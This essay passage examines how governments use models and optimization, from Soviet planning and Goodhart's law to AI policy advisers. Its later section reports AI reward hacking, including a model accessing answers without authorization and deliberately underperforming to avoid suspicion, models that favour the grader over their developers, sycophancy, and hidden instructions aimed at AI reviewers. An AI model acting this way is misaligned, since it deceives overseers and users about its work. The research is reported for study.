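Both governments already wanted to do roughly what the models recommended. Deng wanted fewer births, and New York wanted a cheaper fire department. The calculations helped by making a contested choice look like a finding. Anyone can argue about whether families should be allowed a second child, or whether a poor neighborhood should lose a fire company before a rich one, but it is much harder to dispute a projected population of 4.26 billion, especially without knowing that the projection assumes a fertility rate of 3.0 for a century.

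One way to tell whether a model informed a decision or only defended it is to ask whether a different result would have changed the decision. Song's projections might have passed this test in part, because a table that featured 1.5 children could have strengthened the case for a milder rule. In New York, a different result could have changed which fire companies closed, but the city would still have been under pressure to save money. *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (Swersey, 2018) recounts a similar case in New Haven. In December 1990, with the city's finances in trouble, officials asked Arthur Swersey, who had worked on the New York project, whether they could eliminate a fire company at an acceptably small risk. An analyst can answer that question honestly without considering whether the city should cut something else.

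The people who bore the consequences had little say. Chinese parents couldn't vote the policy out, and they mainly protested by having the child anyway and risking the penalties. New Yorkers had elections, newspapers and a firefighters' union, but they had to challenge the formula behind the closures to contest them on their merits.

Formal models have one advantage over a minister's hunch because critics can check their assumptions and calculations. Demographers used the same kind of projection as Song to show that a two-child limit would have met the official target, and a student with a laptop could now rerun his whole table in a second. But critics need to see the assumptions before the government decides. The two-child study appeared only after the one-child policy had begun, and the Wallaces got access to RAND's fire reports in 1973, the year after the first six fire companies closed.

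## Who decides what the system should maximize?

In both China and New York, the choice of goal did more harm than the arithmetic. Before a computer can calculate anything, somebody has to set the goal by writing an objective function, the formula that gives every possible outcome a single score.

The Soviet clothing factory shows how much depends on this formula. Suppose planners keep the factory's labor, material and methods the same and change only the points they give for each product.

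| Points per coat | Points per pair of boots | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 30 coats, 40 pairs of boots |
| 3 | 1 | 50 coats, no boots |
| 1 | 4 | No coats, 50 pairs of boots |

All three plans are optimal, and a computer would find each of them equally quickly.

The weights don't have to be exact. The mixed plan is best whenever a coat is worth more than a third of a pair of boots and less than two pairs, so valuing it at 1.2 pairs or 1.5 leads to the same plan. But if planners raise the figure from 1.99 to 2.01, the factory stops making boots. Small differences matter most between similar products. If brown and black shoes take the same labor and leather, and a planner gives black ones 1% more points, the best plan contains no brown shoes. The planner can avoid this by making each additional pair worth less than the one before, but then has to decide how fast the value of every product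 falls.

### The given assortment

Leonid Kantorovich, who invented linear programming, mostly avoided choosing weights. His 1939 report, translated into English as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), starts with a workshop that makes an item out of two parts, using three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. The workshop finishes 77 items a day if every machine divides its time to make equal numbers of both parts, and 86 if each machine concentrates on the part it is relatively better at. The planner doesn't have to decide what either part is worth, because one is useless without the other.

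The plywood trust's problem has the same mathematical form. It had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood, and the kinds had to make up 10, 12, 28, 36 and 14% of output. Kantorovich's method produced 5% more than giving every machine the same mix. The earlier proportions came from the design of a product, but the state had set these. Kantorovich presented this as an advantage of socialism, since a capitalist would make whatever brought the most profit. He also mentioned that a factory with no assigned mix could maximize the ruble value of its output, using prices as the weights.

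Economists call fixed proportions of this kind a "given assortment". If the state orders three coats for every four pairs of boots, the clothing factory's best plan is again 30 coats and 40 pairs. If the state orders equal numbers, the best plan is about 33 of each, and if it orders two coats for each pair, the best plan is 40 coats and 20 pairs. Choosing the ratio therefore determines the plan. Cosma Shalizi makes this objection in his essay on Soviet planning, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). Planners who fix the ratio don't need weights, but they still have to compare coats with boots to choose it.

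Inside a factory this is usually harmless, because the ratio comes from a blueprint or a customer's order. But Kantorovich imagined his method working for the whole country, as Boldyrev and Düppe point out in *Programming the USSR*, and no blueprint gives the right ratio of apartments to tanks.

### The Soviet search for a national objective

In the second half of the 1960s, economists at Nikolai Fedorenko's institute in Moscow debated what a socialist economy should maximize. They were working on a program called the System for Optimal Functioning of the Economy (SOFE). *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (Ericson 2018) lists three approaches. Kantorovich and some others maximized production with targets that politicians had set. Vasily Nemchinov, a founder of Soviet mathematical economics, preferred to maximize a function based on "rational, scientifically based norms". A third group wanted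 the function to follow users' demands, with market-like feedback.

Each approach required a political choice. The first took the assortment of goods for the whole country as given, so someone had to choose it. Norms also required a choice, though they sound more objective. A nutritionist can say how much protein keeps people healthy, but not whether the next ruble should buy protein or a larger apartment. Using demand required a choice too, because demand depends on how much money people have, and the Soviet state set most wages.

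A fourth approach suited Marxist doctrine better. Viktor Novozhilov fixed the quantities of final goods and minimized the total labor needed to make them. Katsenelinboigen (1986), an economist who took part in this work for fifteen years, describes the approach in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*. It required the planner to convert a surgeon's hour and a porter's hour into the same unit, which he considers a mistake. Novozhilov also still took the list of final goods as given. Later models compared goods by their usefulness instead, and some theorists described the goal for the whole economy as maximizing people's satisfaction. They could show how prices and profits would connect each enterprise's goal to the national one, but they left open how to measure satisfaction or compare one person's with another's.

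Officials never had to choose among these objectives, because Gosplan rejected the optimal plans. According to Ericson, Gosplan regarded them as forecasts at best, without the binding force a plan should have. Its staff used the results in preliminary discussions, but the results did not influence planning decisions.

Katsenelinboigen thinks many Soviet leaders liked mathematical methods because they seemed to promise a better economy without anyone at the top giving up power. He argues that economic success depends partly on being able to limit what leaders intend, since their intentions may not be good. Optimization instead carries out those intentions more efficiently. An explicit objective function might at least have let others see them. It would also have put in writing how many consumer goods, such as refrigerators, leaders would give up for a missile, which is probably another reason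 no leader asked for one.

### Twelve million weights

Shalizi considers what writing down a full set of weights would have required. He cites the economist Alec Nove's figure of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983, down to individual types of ball bearing. To account for transport, the plan also has to distinguish a winter coat in Smolensk from the same coat in Moscow. A planner who set one weight every second without stopping would need 139 days for the products alone, and about 380 years if each product needed a separate weight in each of a thousand locations.

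Shalizi concludes that any one planner would have to invent most of the weights or produce them by some arbitrary rule. This part of his argument is weaker now, because the labor of setting weights is no longer a serious obstacle. A language model could quickly propose millions of them and base many on evidence, such as the distribution of shoe sizes.

His political objections don't depend on how long the job takes. People want different things, and nobody can read a plan with 12 million entries, so citizens could only debate and vote on summaries. Suppose they choose a plan that promises 10% more footwear. Officials then have to decide how much of it will be work boots, how much will be children's sandals, and which towns will get them. These decisions depend on values as much as the vote did, but technicians handle them as details. A dictator can't have real preferences about 12 million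 goods either, so he also has to leave the details to his staff.

Even a plan that everyone supported could disappoint people, because they are often wrong about what they will want. Shalizi thinks that planners would therefore need constant feedback from users, and that no proposed substitute for the market provides it as well as the market does. But he doesn't think markets avoid the problem of how to weight different people's wants. A market counts wants in proportion to the money people can spend, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's hunger. Firms can plan internally because profit gives them a clear, narrow goal. A government has no equivalent, and profit would make little sense as a goal for a whole country, since money is only a claim on what other people produce.

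### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps citizens could rank the options themselves and let a formula combine their rankings, though the economist Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that every such formula has a flaw.

Suppose a town can afford a clinic, a school or a road, and its voters fall into three equal groups:

- The first group prefers the clinic, then the school, then the road.
- The second prefers the school, then the road, then the clinic.
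- The third prefers the road, then the clinic, then the school.

Two-thirds of the voters prefer the clinic to the school, two-thirds prefer the school to the road, and two-thirds prefer the road to the clinic. Whichever project the council builds, there is another that two-thirds of the voters prefer.

Arrow's theorem covers every rule for combining rankings, including rules far more complicated than majority voting. It applies when there are at least three options and the rule has to produce a consistent group ranking from any rankings the voters might submit. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

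- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always become the group's.

Most practical rules break the second condition. Suppose each voter gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. Three voters rank the clinic first, the school second and the road third, while two rank the school first, the road second and the clinic third. The school wins with seven points to the clinic's six. If the council drops the road, which was nobody's first choice, and voters give one point to whichever remaining option they prefer, the clinic wins by three to two. An official who decides whether the road appears on the ballot can therefore decide whether the town gets a clinic.

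Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting works well when the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. Arrow assumed that voters only rank options. If they could report how strongly they felt on a common scale, other rules would become possible, but someone would have to decide that one person's "strongly" equals another's. Arrow's result means that software for combining preferences needs a rule that somebody chose, and that a different rule could produce a different winner from the same votes. It doesn't prove that democracy is impossible or that all voting rules are equally bad.

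### Can anyone optimize a trade-off?

The computer scientist Benjamin Recht argued more broadly in 2023 that nobody can optimize a trade-off. A computer can find the plans in which getting more of one thing means giving up some of another. For the clothing factory, it can rule out 20 coats and 20 pairs of boots as wasteful. But it can't determine whether 30 coats and 40 pairs are better than 50 coats until someone decides how much a coat is worth relative to a pair of boots.

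Many government decisions involve goods that are harder to compare than clothes. The political scientist Herbert Simon and his coauthors gave the example of the Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the 1930s and early 1940s. It was supposed to both help the unemployed immediately and stimulate the economy, but the best project for one purpose could be a poor choice for the other. Officials had to keep adjusting the balance between the two.

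Governments do sometimes value unlike goods on one scale. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million, based on research into how much people will pay or accept for small changes in risk. A figure like this lets officials compare a crash barrier with a faster road, and can stop them from spending $50 million to save a life in one place while refusing to spend $1 million in another. So the claim is too strong if it means that nobody can calculate with trade-offs, but it is right that officials can't use the calculation to justify the exchange rate it depends on. The department could have used a higher figure, or given extra weight to children, without making a mathematical error.

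The Cabinet AI Advisor in the United Arab Emirates has this problem too. Combining separate financial, economic, social and environmental assessments into one recommendation requires a judgment about how much environmental damage a given financial gain is worth, even if that judgment is never expressed as a number.

### Experiments with AI

In several experiments, researchers have used AI to choose between competing goals, or to find out which goals people want.

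In the earliest of these, the researchers chose the goal. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a program to set income taxes in a simulated economy where workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The workers learned to respond to the taxes while the program learned to set them. One of the program's objectives was equality multiplied by productivity, and in an early version it scored 16% higher on this than a well-known tax formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

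The simulation was useful for seeing how workers might react to a tax, but the researchers chose to score tax plans by multiplying productivity by equality, and economics offers no way to determine which formula is right. Suppose one plan gives productivity of 100 and equality of 0.5, and another gives 80 and 0.7. Multiplying gives 50 and 56, so the second plan wins. If the researchers had given equality less influence by taking its square root, the scores would be about 71 and 67, and the first plan would win.

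In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried basing an AI's goal on people's votes. They had groups of four play a game with unequal amounts of money. Players could put some of their money into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then shared the fund among them. The researchers trained an AI to design a rule that players would vote for. Most human players preferred its rule to several standard ones, including equal shares and shares in proportion to each player's contribution. The AI's rule took into account how much players contributed relative to what they had, so a poor player who gave most of a small sum did well.

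This improves on having researchers choose the formula, but the AI still had an objective, which was to win votes. The team recognized that such a system could serve a majority at a minority's expense. Players also voted on a rule they had just experienced in a game that lasted minutes, whereas a country can't try several pension systems before voting on one.

#### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, dealt with opinions instead of payoffs. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with more than 5,000 participants in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote a private opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings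 and showed the group the winning statement. Members then criticized the statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The researchers also found that the revised statements took account of minority criticisms. The system used an established voting rule to combine the rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies, but the risk is small when people can reject or criticize the result.

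A larger limitation is that common ground can be vague. A group might agree that the government should improve public transport without placing an unfair burden on taxpayers. To turn that into a budget, a minister must decide how much to spend and whom to tax, and the group would have disagreed about those choices. The Habermas Machine seems better suited to finding where people agree than to setting weights.

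#### Representing disagreement

Other researchers have stopped looking for a single statement. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues used a language model to write five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The statements represented a group's opinions in proportion to how many people held them, so if a fifth of the people shared a distinctive view, one of the five statements should reflect it. Of 100 participants, 93 said their assigned statement represented them mostly or perfectly.

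In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) added a limit on the total length of the statements and proved that the method still works reasonably well when the language model makes small mistakes. They tested it on people's suggestions for improving a city and on drug reviews. The method is valuable for a government consultation because a large majority can't crowd out everyone else. But a council that receives five incompatible statements still has to decide what to do, and it may be right to leave that decision to the council.

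### Values that come with the model

A government that buys an AI model also gets values that the developer chose. Some developers publish these values. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains the version released on October 29. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, so models should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company also retired much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

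The emphasis on instructions mostly helps a ministry. If officials tell the model to minimize total waiting time for buses, it should do so. But officials will rarely specify everything, so the model has to fill in the details, much as Shalizi's technicians would. Five values don't settle those details, because they can conflict. Suppose a health ministry asks for "the best" policy on sugary drinks. A tax might reduce harm, while leaving people alone might respect their agency. The answer will depend on how the model was trained to balance the two, and a ministry that doesn't state its own preference may adopt the model's without noticing.

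OpenAI has sought public input on its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who compared possible AI responses to sensitive questions. Their preferences largely agreed with the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected others. OpenAI consulted the public more than Gosplan did, but the company still makes the decisions. The sample was also spread over many countries, with too few people from any one of them to show a government what its own citizens want.

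Published values may also differ from the ones a model picks up in training. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and worked out which weights on those outcomes would best explain the answers. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted. However, answers to artificial questions may not predict what a model does when it analyzes a policy. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell also found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in how researchers pose such questions can change the values that models appear to have. That weakens the claim that models have fixed weights, but it is also a problem for a ministry, which would get different advice depending on how an official phrased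 the request.

A model's country of origin can matter too. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had models describe about 4,000 political figures and compared how favorable the descriptions were. The differences between Western and Chinese models tended to follow the politics of the places where companies developed them. A government worried about this can download a model with public weights and train it further on examples of the advice it wants. Its technicians then have to write or select those examples, and in doing so they will settle many questions of value that no minister or voter has considered.

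## What happens to measurements once rewards depend on them?

A government that has chosen a goal needs figures that show how close it is to reaching it. The people who supply those figures are often the people it rewards or punishes for them. This gives them a reason to work toward the figure instead of the goal, or to report a better figure than the true one.

### Success indicators

Economists use the term "success indicator" for a figure that determined a Soviet manager's pay and career. The best-known story about them, in which a factory meets its tonnage target by making one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) describes a real example, in which planners often tracked thousands of types of steel tube by the total tonnage of a few broad classes. Thick tubes were the easiest way to produce a ton, so factories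 made too many of them and thin ones were always scarce. The planners' tables still balanced, because the tons produced matched the tons required.

*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) reports that a factory director who missed a month's output target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. Directors at 99% of the target therefore had a strong incentive to report another 1%, even by counting unfinished goods. But a director stuck at 80% had little reason to reach 85%, and might do better to save the extra output for next month.

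### The ratchet effect

Planners usually based each year's target on the previous year's results. A simple version of their rule is

next target = current target + *k* × (output − current target),

where *k* is the share of any surplus that planners add to the next target. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and a director earns 10 rubles for every machine above the target. (Real bonuses also depended on reaching the target at all, which this example leaves out.) The director could make one extra machine this year while keeping output in later years the same.

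The extra machine earns 10 rubles now. But it raises next year's target by 0.5, which costs the director 5 rubles. Half of the increase remains the year after, costing 2.5 rubles, then half of that, and so on. If the director values each year's money at 0.9 times the previous year's, the total loss is

10 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 0.25 + 0.9³ × 0.125 + …) = 10 × 0.45 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 8.2 rubles.

Higher targets in later years cancel about 82% of the bonus. If making the extra machine is 3 rubles' worth of trouble for the director, it is worth making under a fixed target but not under this rule. With a yearly discount factor *d*, the share of the bonus lost is *dk* / (1 − *d*(1 − *k*)), so a director who cared about future years as much as the present one (*d* = 1) would gain nothing.

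The ratchet effect gives managers a reason to hide what they can produce. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director fulfills the plan by 105% but never by 125%. Harrison found a textile factory near Vladimir that met its plan with equipment it had not declared and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan that used undeclared land to make its yields look higher.

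Moving managers around weakens the ratchet, because a director who expects to leave next year keeps nearly the whole bonus and a successor faces the higher target. But it also helps managers who lie outright, since some of them hope to leave before anyone notices.

### Add-ons

When a factory's hidden reserves ran out, its managers could report goods that didn't exist. Russians called these *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied the records of a crackdown that led to 160 trials in 1946 and 1947. He also studied 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators had confirmed. Where the records give a figure, the fraud averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party's cases.

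Soviet emigrants had told Western researchers that small lies were everywhere but large ones were rare. The archives show that large frauds could go on for months, usually because someone who should have reported them was helping. These cases don't refute the emigrants' account, because officials probably selected the worst ones for attention. In August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk told Moscow it had completed the month's plan, which it didn't finish until mid-September. The regional party secretary knew the factory was also behind on September's plan, but only told the director to catch up by October 5. The factory then won third prize in a national competition, and grumbling by its workers probably exposed the fraud.

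Fraud in the countryside required more people. In 1960 the Ovruch district in Ukraine was short of potatoes, so officials gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons that the farms would supposedly store until spring. The state paid the farms 340 rubles a ton. When no potatoes appeared in the spring, the farms "bought them back" at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. On paper, the farms had met the plan and the purchasing office had made a sale at the correct profit. But the farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and workers in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

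A notorious case began in Riazan, a province near Moscow. Khrushchev wanted the country to match American meat consumption by 1965, and the local party leader, Aleksei Larionov, made extravagant promises that other regions then copied. To meet them, officials slaughtered breeding stock and counted the same meat several times as it passed between provinces, and Larionov eventually shot himself.

Harrison's cases of false reporting came in waves, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and the frauds were bigger in the years with more of them. Nove had suggested that false reporting might do little harm to growth statistics, because if managers overstate output by 5% every year, the level is wrong but the growth rate is right. An exaggeration that grows whenever leaders demand more distorts the growth rate too, and is much harder for a statistician to correct than a constant one.

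### China's harvest reports

False reports had their worst consequences in China during the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialize the country and collectivize its farms. Local officials competed to announce record harvests. The government claimed 375 million tons of grain for 1958, when the real harvest was about 200 million. It then took grain from the villages as if the surplus existed. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tons, but the state took more grain than the year before and exported about 4 million tons.

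Estimates of deaths in the Great Leap Forward famine range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. Bad weather and the diversion of farmers into making steel also reduced the harvests. But an honest count of the grain would have shown the government that its purchases were leaving villages without enough to eat. After Mao Zedong purged his defense minister in 1959 for criticizing the campaign, officials had even less reason to report honestly.

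### Growth figures and night lights

Modern governments exaggerate too, and satellite measurements of lights at night can help estimate by how much. Lights usually get brighter as an economy grows, and a finance ministry can't easily fake them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared lights with official growth figures and found that autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in light. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so real growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title.

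Manipulation is the most likely explanation for the gap. Differences in how much light economies produce could explain part of it, but the gap persists after Martinez accounts for many such differences, and it is larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face fewer constraints.

Martinez's comparison uses democracies as the baseline for honest reporting, but their reporting is not entirely honest. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites Greek debt figures in 2009 and Argentine inflation figures in 2014 as examples. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues studied night lights in democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1% went with a 0.5% rise in support for the government. If democracies also exaggerate growth, autocracies may overstate it by more than Martinez estimates.

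### Waiting times in England

Bevan and Hood studied public targets in a country with a free press and elections. From 2001 the English health service gave each organization a rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. The government published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated organizations could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this "targets and terror" and compare it to a mild version of Soviet planning.

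One target required that patients be able to see a family doctor within 48 hours. Some practices met it by refusing to book appointments any further ahead, so a patient who wanted to see the doctor next week had to call again next week. Emergency departments had a four-hour waiting target, and some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside, where the wait did not yet count toward the four hours.

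Yet the main target did reduce waiting times for treatment. They fell "sharply and steadily" in England, according to Nicholas Timmins, a health policy writer quoted by LSE, where Bevan taught. Scotland used targets without the same penalties, and Carol Propper and colleagues found in 2008 that waits had fallen further in England. Long waits had been a problem for forty years, so reducing them was a large benefit that probably outweighed a good deal of gaming.

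A government can't tell from the target figures alone how much gaming there has been. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* lists four possibilities when an organization reports success. Everything may be fine, or care may have become worse where nobody was measuring it. The organization may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, as the doctors did with appointments, or missed the target and falsified the data.

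### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in British monetary policy. A statistical pattern that had held for years tended to break down once the government used it for control. Goodhart's law is now the general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once people use it as a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen:

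- Regressional: a high score is partly luck. Suppose a ministry tries 100 job schemes, and half of the variation in their results is chance. If the best scheme scores 20 points above average, its real advantage is probably nearer 10.
- Extremal: a pattern holds in the normal range but not far outside it. Sowing more seed usually gives a bigger harvest, but during the Great Leap Forward officials had farmers plant so densely that seedlings choked each other.
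- Causal: changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Patients who recover quickly leave the hospital early, but sending patients home early doesn't make them recover.
- Adversarial: people respond to the measure in their own interest, as Soviet managers did.

Only the last requires anyone to be dishonest or even selfish. A computer can make the first two worse just by searching more options, since the top scorer among a million policies is likely to owe more to luck, or to be more unusual, than the top scorer among a hundred.

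### Three ways this can affect AI advice

These problems could arise in three ways when governments use AI advisers. Officials can shape the information the system receives, the system can exploit the measure its developers trained it on, and it can tell its users what they want to hear.

#### Officials shape the inputs

AI advisers will rely heavily on official statistics, and leaders sometimes punish the people who produce them. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked the results. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. After such a dismissal, statisticians know they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome number, though this doesn't prove that anyone later changed one.

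People can also tailor their writing to influence the AI that assesses it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, some in white text on a white background. A ministry that knows an AI will assess its proposal has the same temptation as these academics. The Cabinet AI Advisor in the United Arab Emirates uses only approved sources. This should keep out strangers' hidden text, but it gives more influence to whoever approves the sources.

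Automated targets could also bring back the ratchet. If software resets each office's target to last year's output, *k* is 1 and, by the formula above, later targets cancel 90% of the bonus instead of 82%. More responsive forecasting would then give officials more reason to hide what they can do.

#### The system exploits its own measure

Developers train most advanced models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a process called the grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

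*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a very simple case. Small artificial agents were rewarded for satisfying simulated needs, which was meant to encourage them to solve a task. When they could reset those needs with an easy action, they did that repeatedly and stopped solving the task. A computer then searched for a better reward, but the one it found gave no protection against an effortless reset that had been absent during the search. A ministry that tests a benefits formula on old records has the same problem, because the records can't show how people will react to the new rules.

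Much stronger models also do this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reviews several examples. The testing organization METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Nove's wise director stopped at 105% for a different reason, but in both cases the person reading the score learned less than they thought.

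Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether a model behaves well because its developers want it to or because the grader rewards it. Normally nobody can tell, because the developers and the grader favor the same behavior. The researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set described the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise.

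| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The version from late in training mostly did whatever it predicted the grader would reward, even when its developers wanted something else. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so a commercial model may behave better. The trend also varied between tests.

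In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji reported trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and not finding the effect. The variety of a model's training may partly explain why reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If this holds in real models, it would be awkward for governments, because an AI that advises a whole cabinet needs varied training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread, which should make ideas like this easier to test.

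Training can also spread habits that nobody rewards. In experiments with small language models, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training (2026)* found that a trait became more common if it was correlated with what the grader rewarded. Suppose a grader rewards accurate briefings, and confident drafts average 0.8 points and cautious ones 0.6 because the confident ones happen to be more accurate. If half the drafts are confident, and each kind becomes more common in proportion to its score, the confident share rises to 0.4/0.7 ≈ 57% after one round. The model could then sound just as confident on a subject where it is often wrong.

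Even a model with no such habits can exploit a bad measure if a government asks it to improve that measure. Software told to minimize the recorded wait for a doctor might well propose the 48-hour booking rule, because the rule does reduce the recorded wait. Officials can at least read the proposal before anyone acts on it, which they could not do when a Soviet factory exploited a measure.

#### The adviser says what pleases

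Khrushchev believed Larionov's promises because they were what he wanted to hear. A chatbot has no career to protect, but developers often train models on users' approval, which can also favor answers that users want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other parts of the training that had limited flattery.

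That was an extreme case, but milder flattery is common. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in October 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. The study concerned personal disputes, and ministers have staff who may disagree with a chatbot, but ministers choosing between two AI advisers may well prefer the one that agrees with them.

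Ministers may not even have to state a preference for a model to cater to it. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained separate models to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. One of the leader-pleasing models read invented documents saying that European law favored a certain coding style. It inferred that the leaders must want to comply and adopted the style. A model that has learned to please a minister could similarly infer the desired answer from old speeches or an official's wording of the request.

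### Can AI catch false reports?

The best counterargument is that AI can compare far more records than Gosplan's clerks could. Several of the frauds Harrison describes left obvious traces. The tank factory reported no output for the first two weeks of October 1943. In Cheliabinsk, builders recorded more than half of the 1960 housing plan as completed in December, when officials accepted 36 apartment blocks without floors, plumbing or heating, some of them without roofs. A program could easily have flagged both cases, and could have compared the Ovruch farms' potato sales with railway records.

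Outside checks seem to keep people honest. Martinez found that autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can verify, such as international trade, according to Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*. They exaggerate mainly public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't easily check. Checking some figures can therefore push the lying into others, and AI will help most if it makes new kinds of figures verifiable.

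Additional records help only if they are independent. Suppose three records of a potato delivery each have a 10% chance of being false. If different people write them without consulting each other, the chance that all three are false is 0.1%. If the same officials arrange all three, the chance is still 10%. In Ovruch, the buyer's and seller's papers matched perfectly. Harrison found that schemes in which buyers became full partners involved more than twelve people on average, and the largest involved 76.

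A new source may also stop being independent once rewards depend on it. Mayors might leave streetlights on, for example, if their promotions depended on satellite images. Farrell and Shalizi warn in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a statistical model may give no sign that a case is unlike the data it was built on. A new kind of fraud is such a case. Automated monitoring and random audits might catch some of what ordinary comparisons miss.

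Detecting false reports also helps only if someone wants to know about them. The Soviet party's own investigators admitted in 1961 that they had received warnings about false reports in agriculture and had not passed them on to the leadership. Better software would have produced more warnings, but the investigators were already ignoring the ones they had.

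## Was computing power the obstacle, and is it still?

Planners with honest figures still have to turn them into a plan, and economists argued for decades about whether anyone could do the arithmetic. In the 1930s Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that planners would have to solve thousands of equations at once, which they considered impossible in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left over.

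By 1967 Lange thought computers had made his answer much simpler, and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" (quoted in Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024, *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*). He thought planners could put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He gave no calculation to support this estimate, and he conceded that some problems might be too large for any computer.

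Whether he was right depends on whether the computer has to balance a plan or optimize it. Balancing means finding the inputs needed to produce a given list of outputs, as Gosplan tried to do with its tables. Optimizing means choosing the best of all the plans that balance, which takes far more computation.

### A thousand years per plan

In 2012 Cosma Shalizi estimated how long it would take to optimize the Soviet economy in full detail. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* uses the best guarantee then available for linear programming. For a problem with *n* quantities to choose and *m* constraints, the number of steps is at most proportional to

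(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*),

where *ε* is the error that planners will accept. If the constraints increase in step with the quantities, the work grows roughly as *n*^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long.

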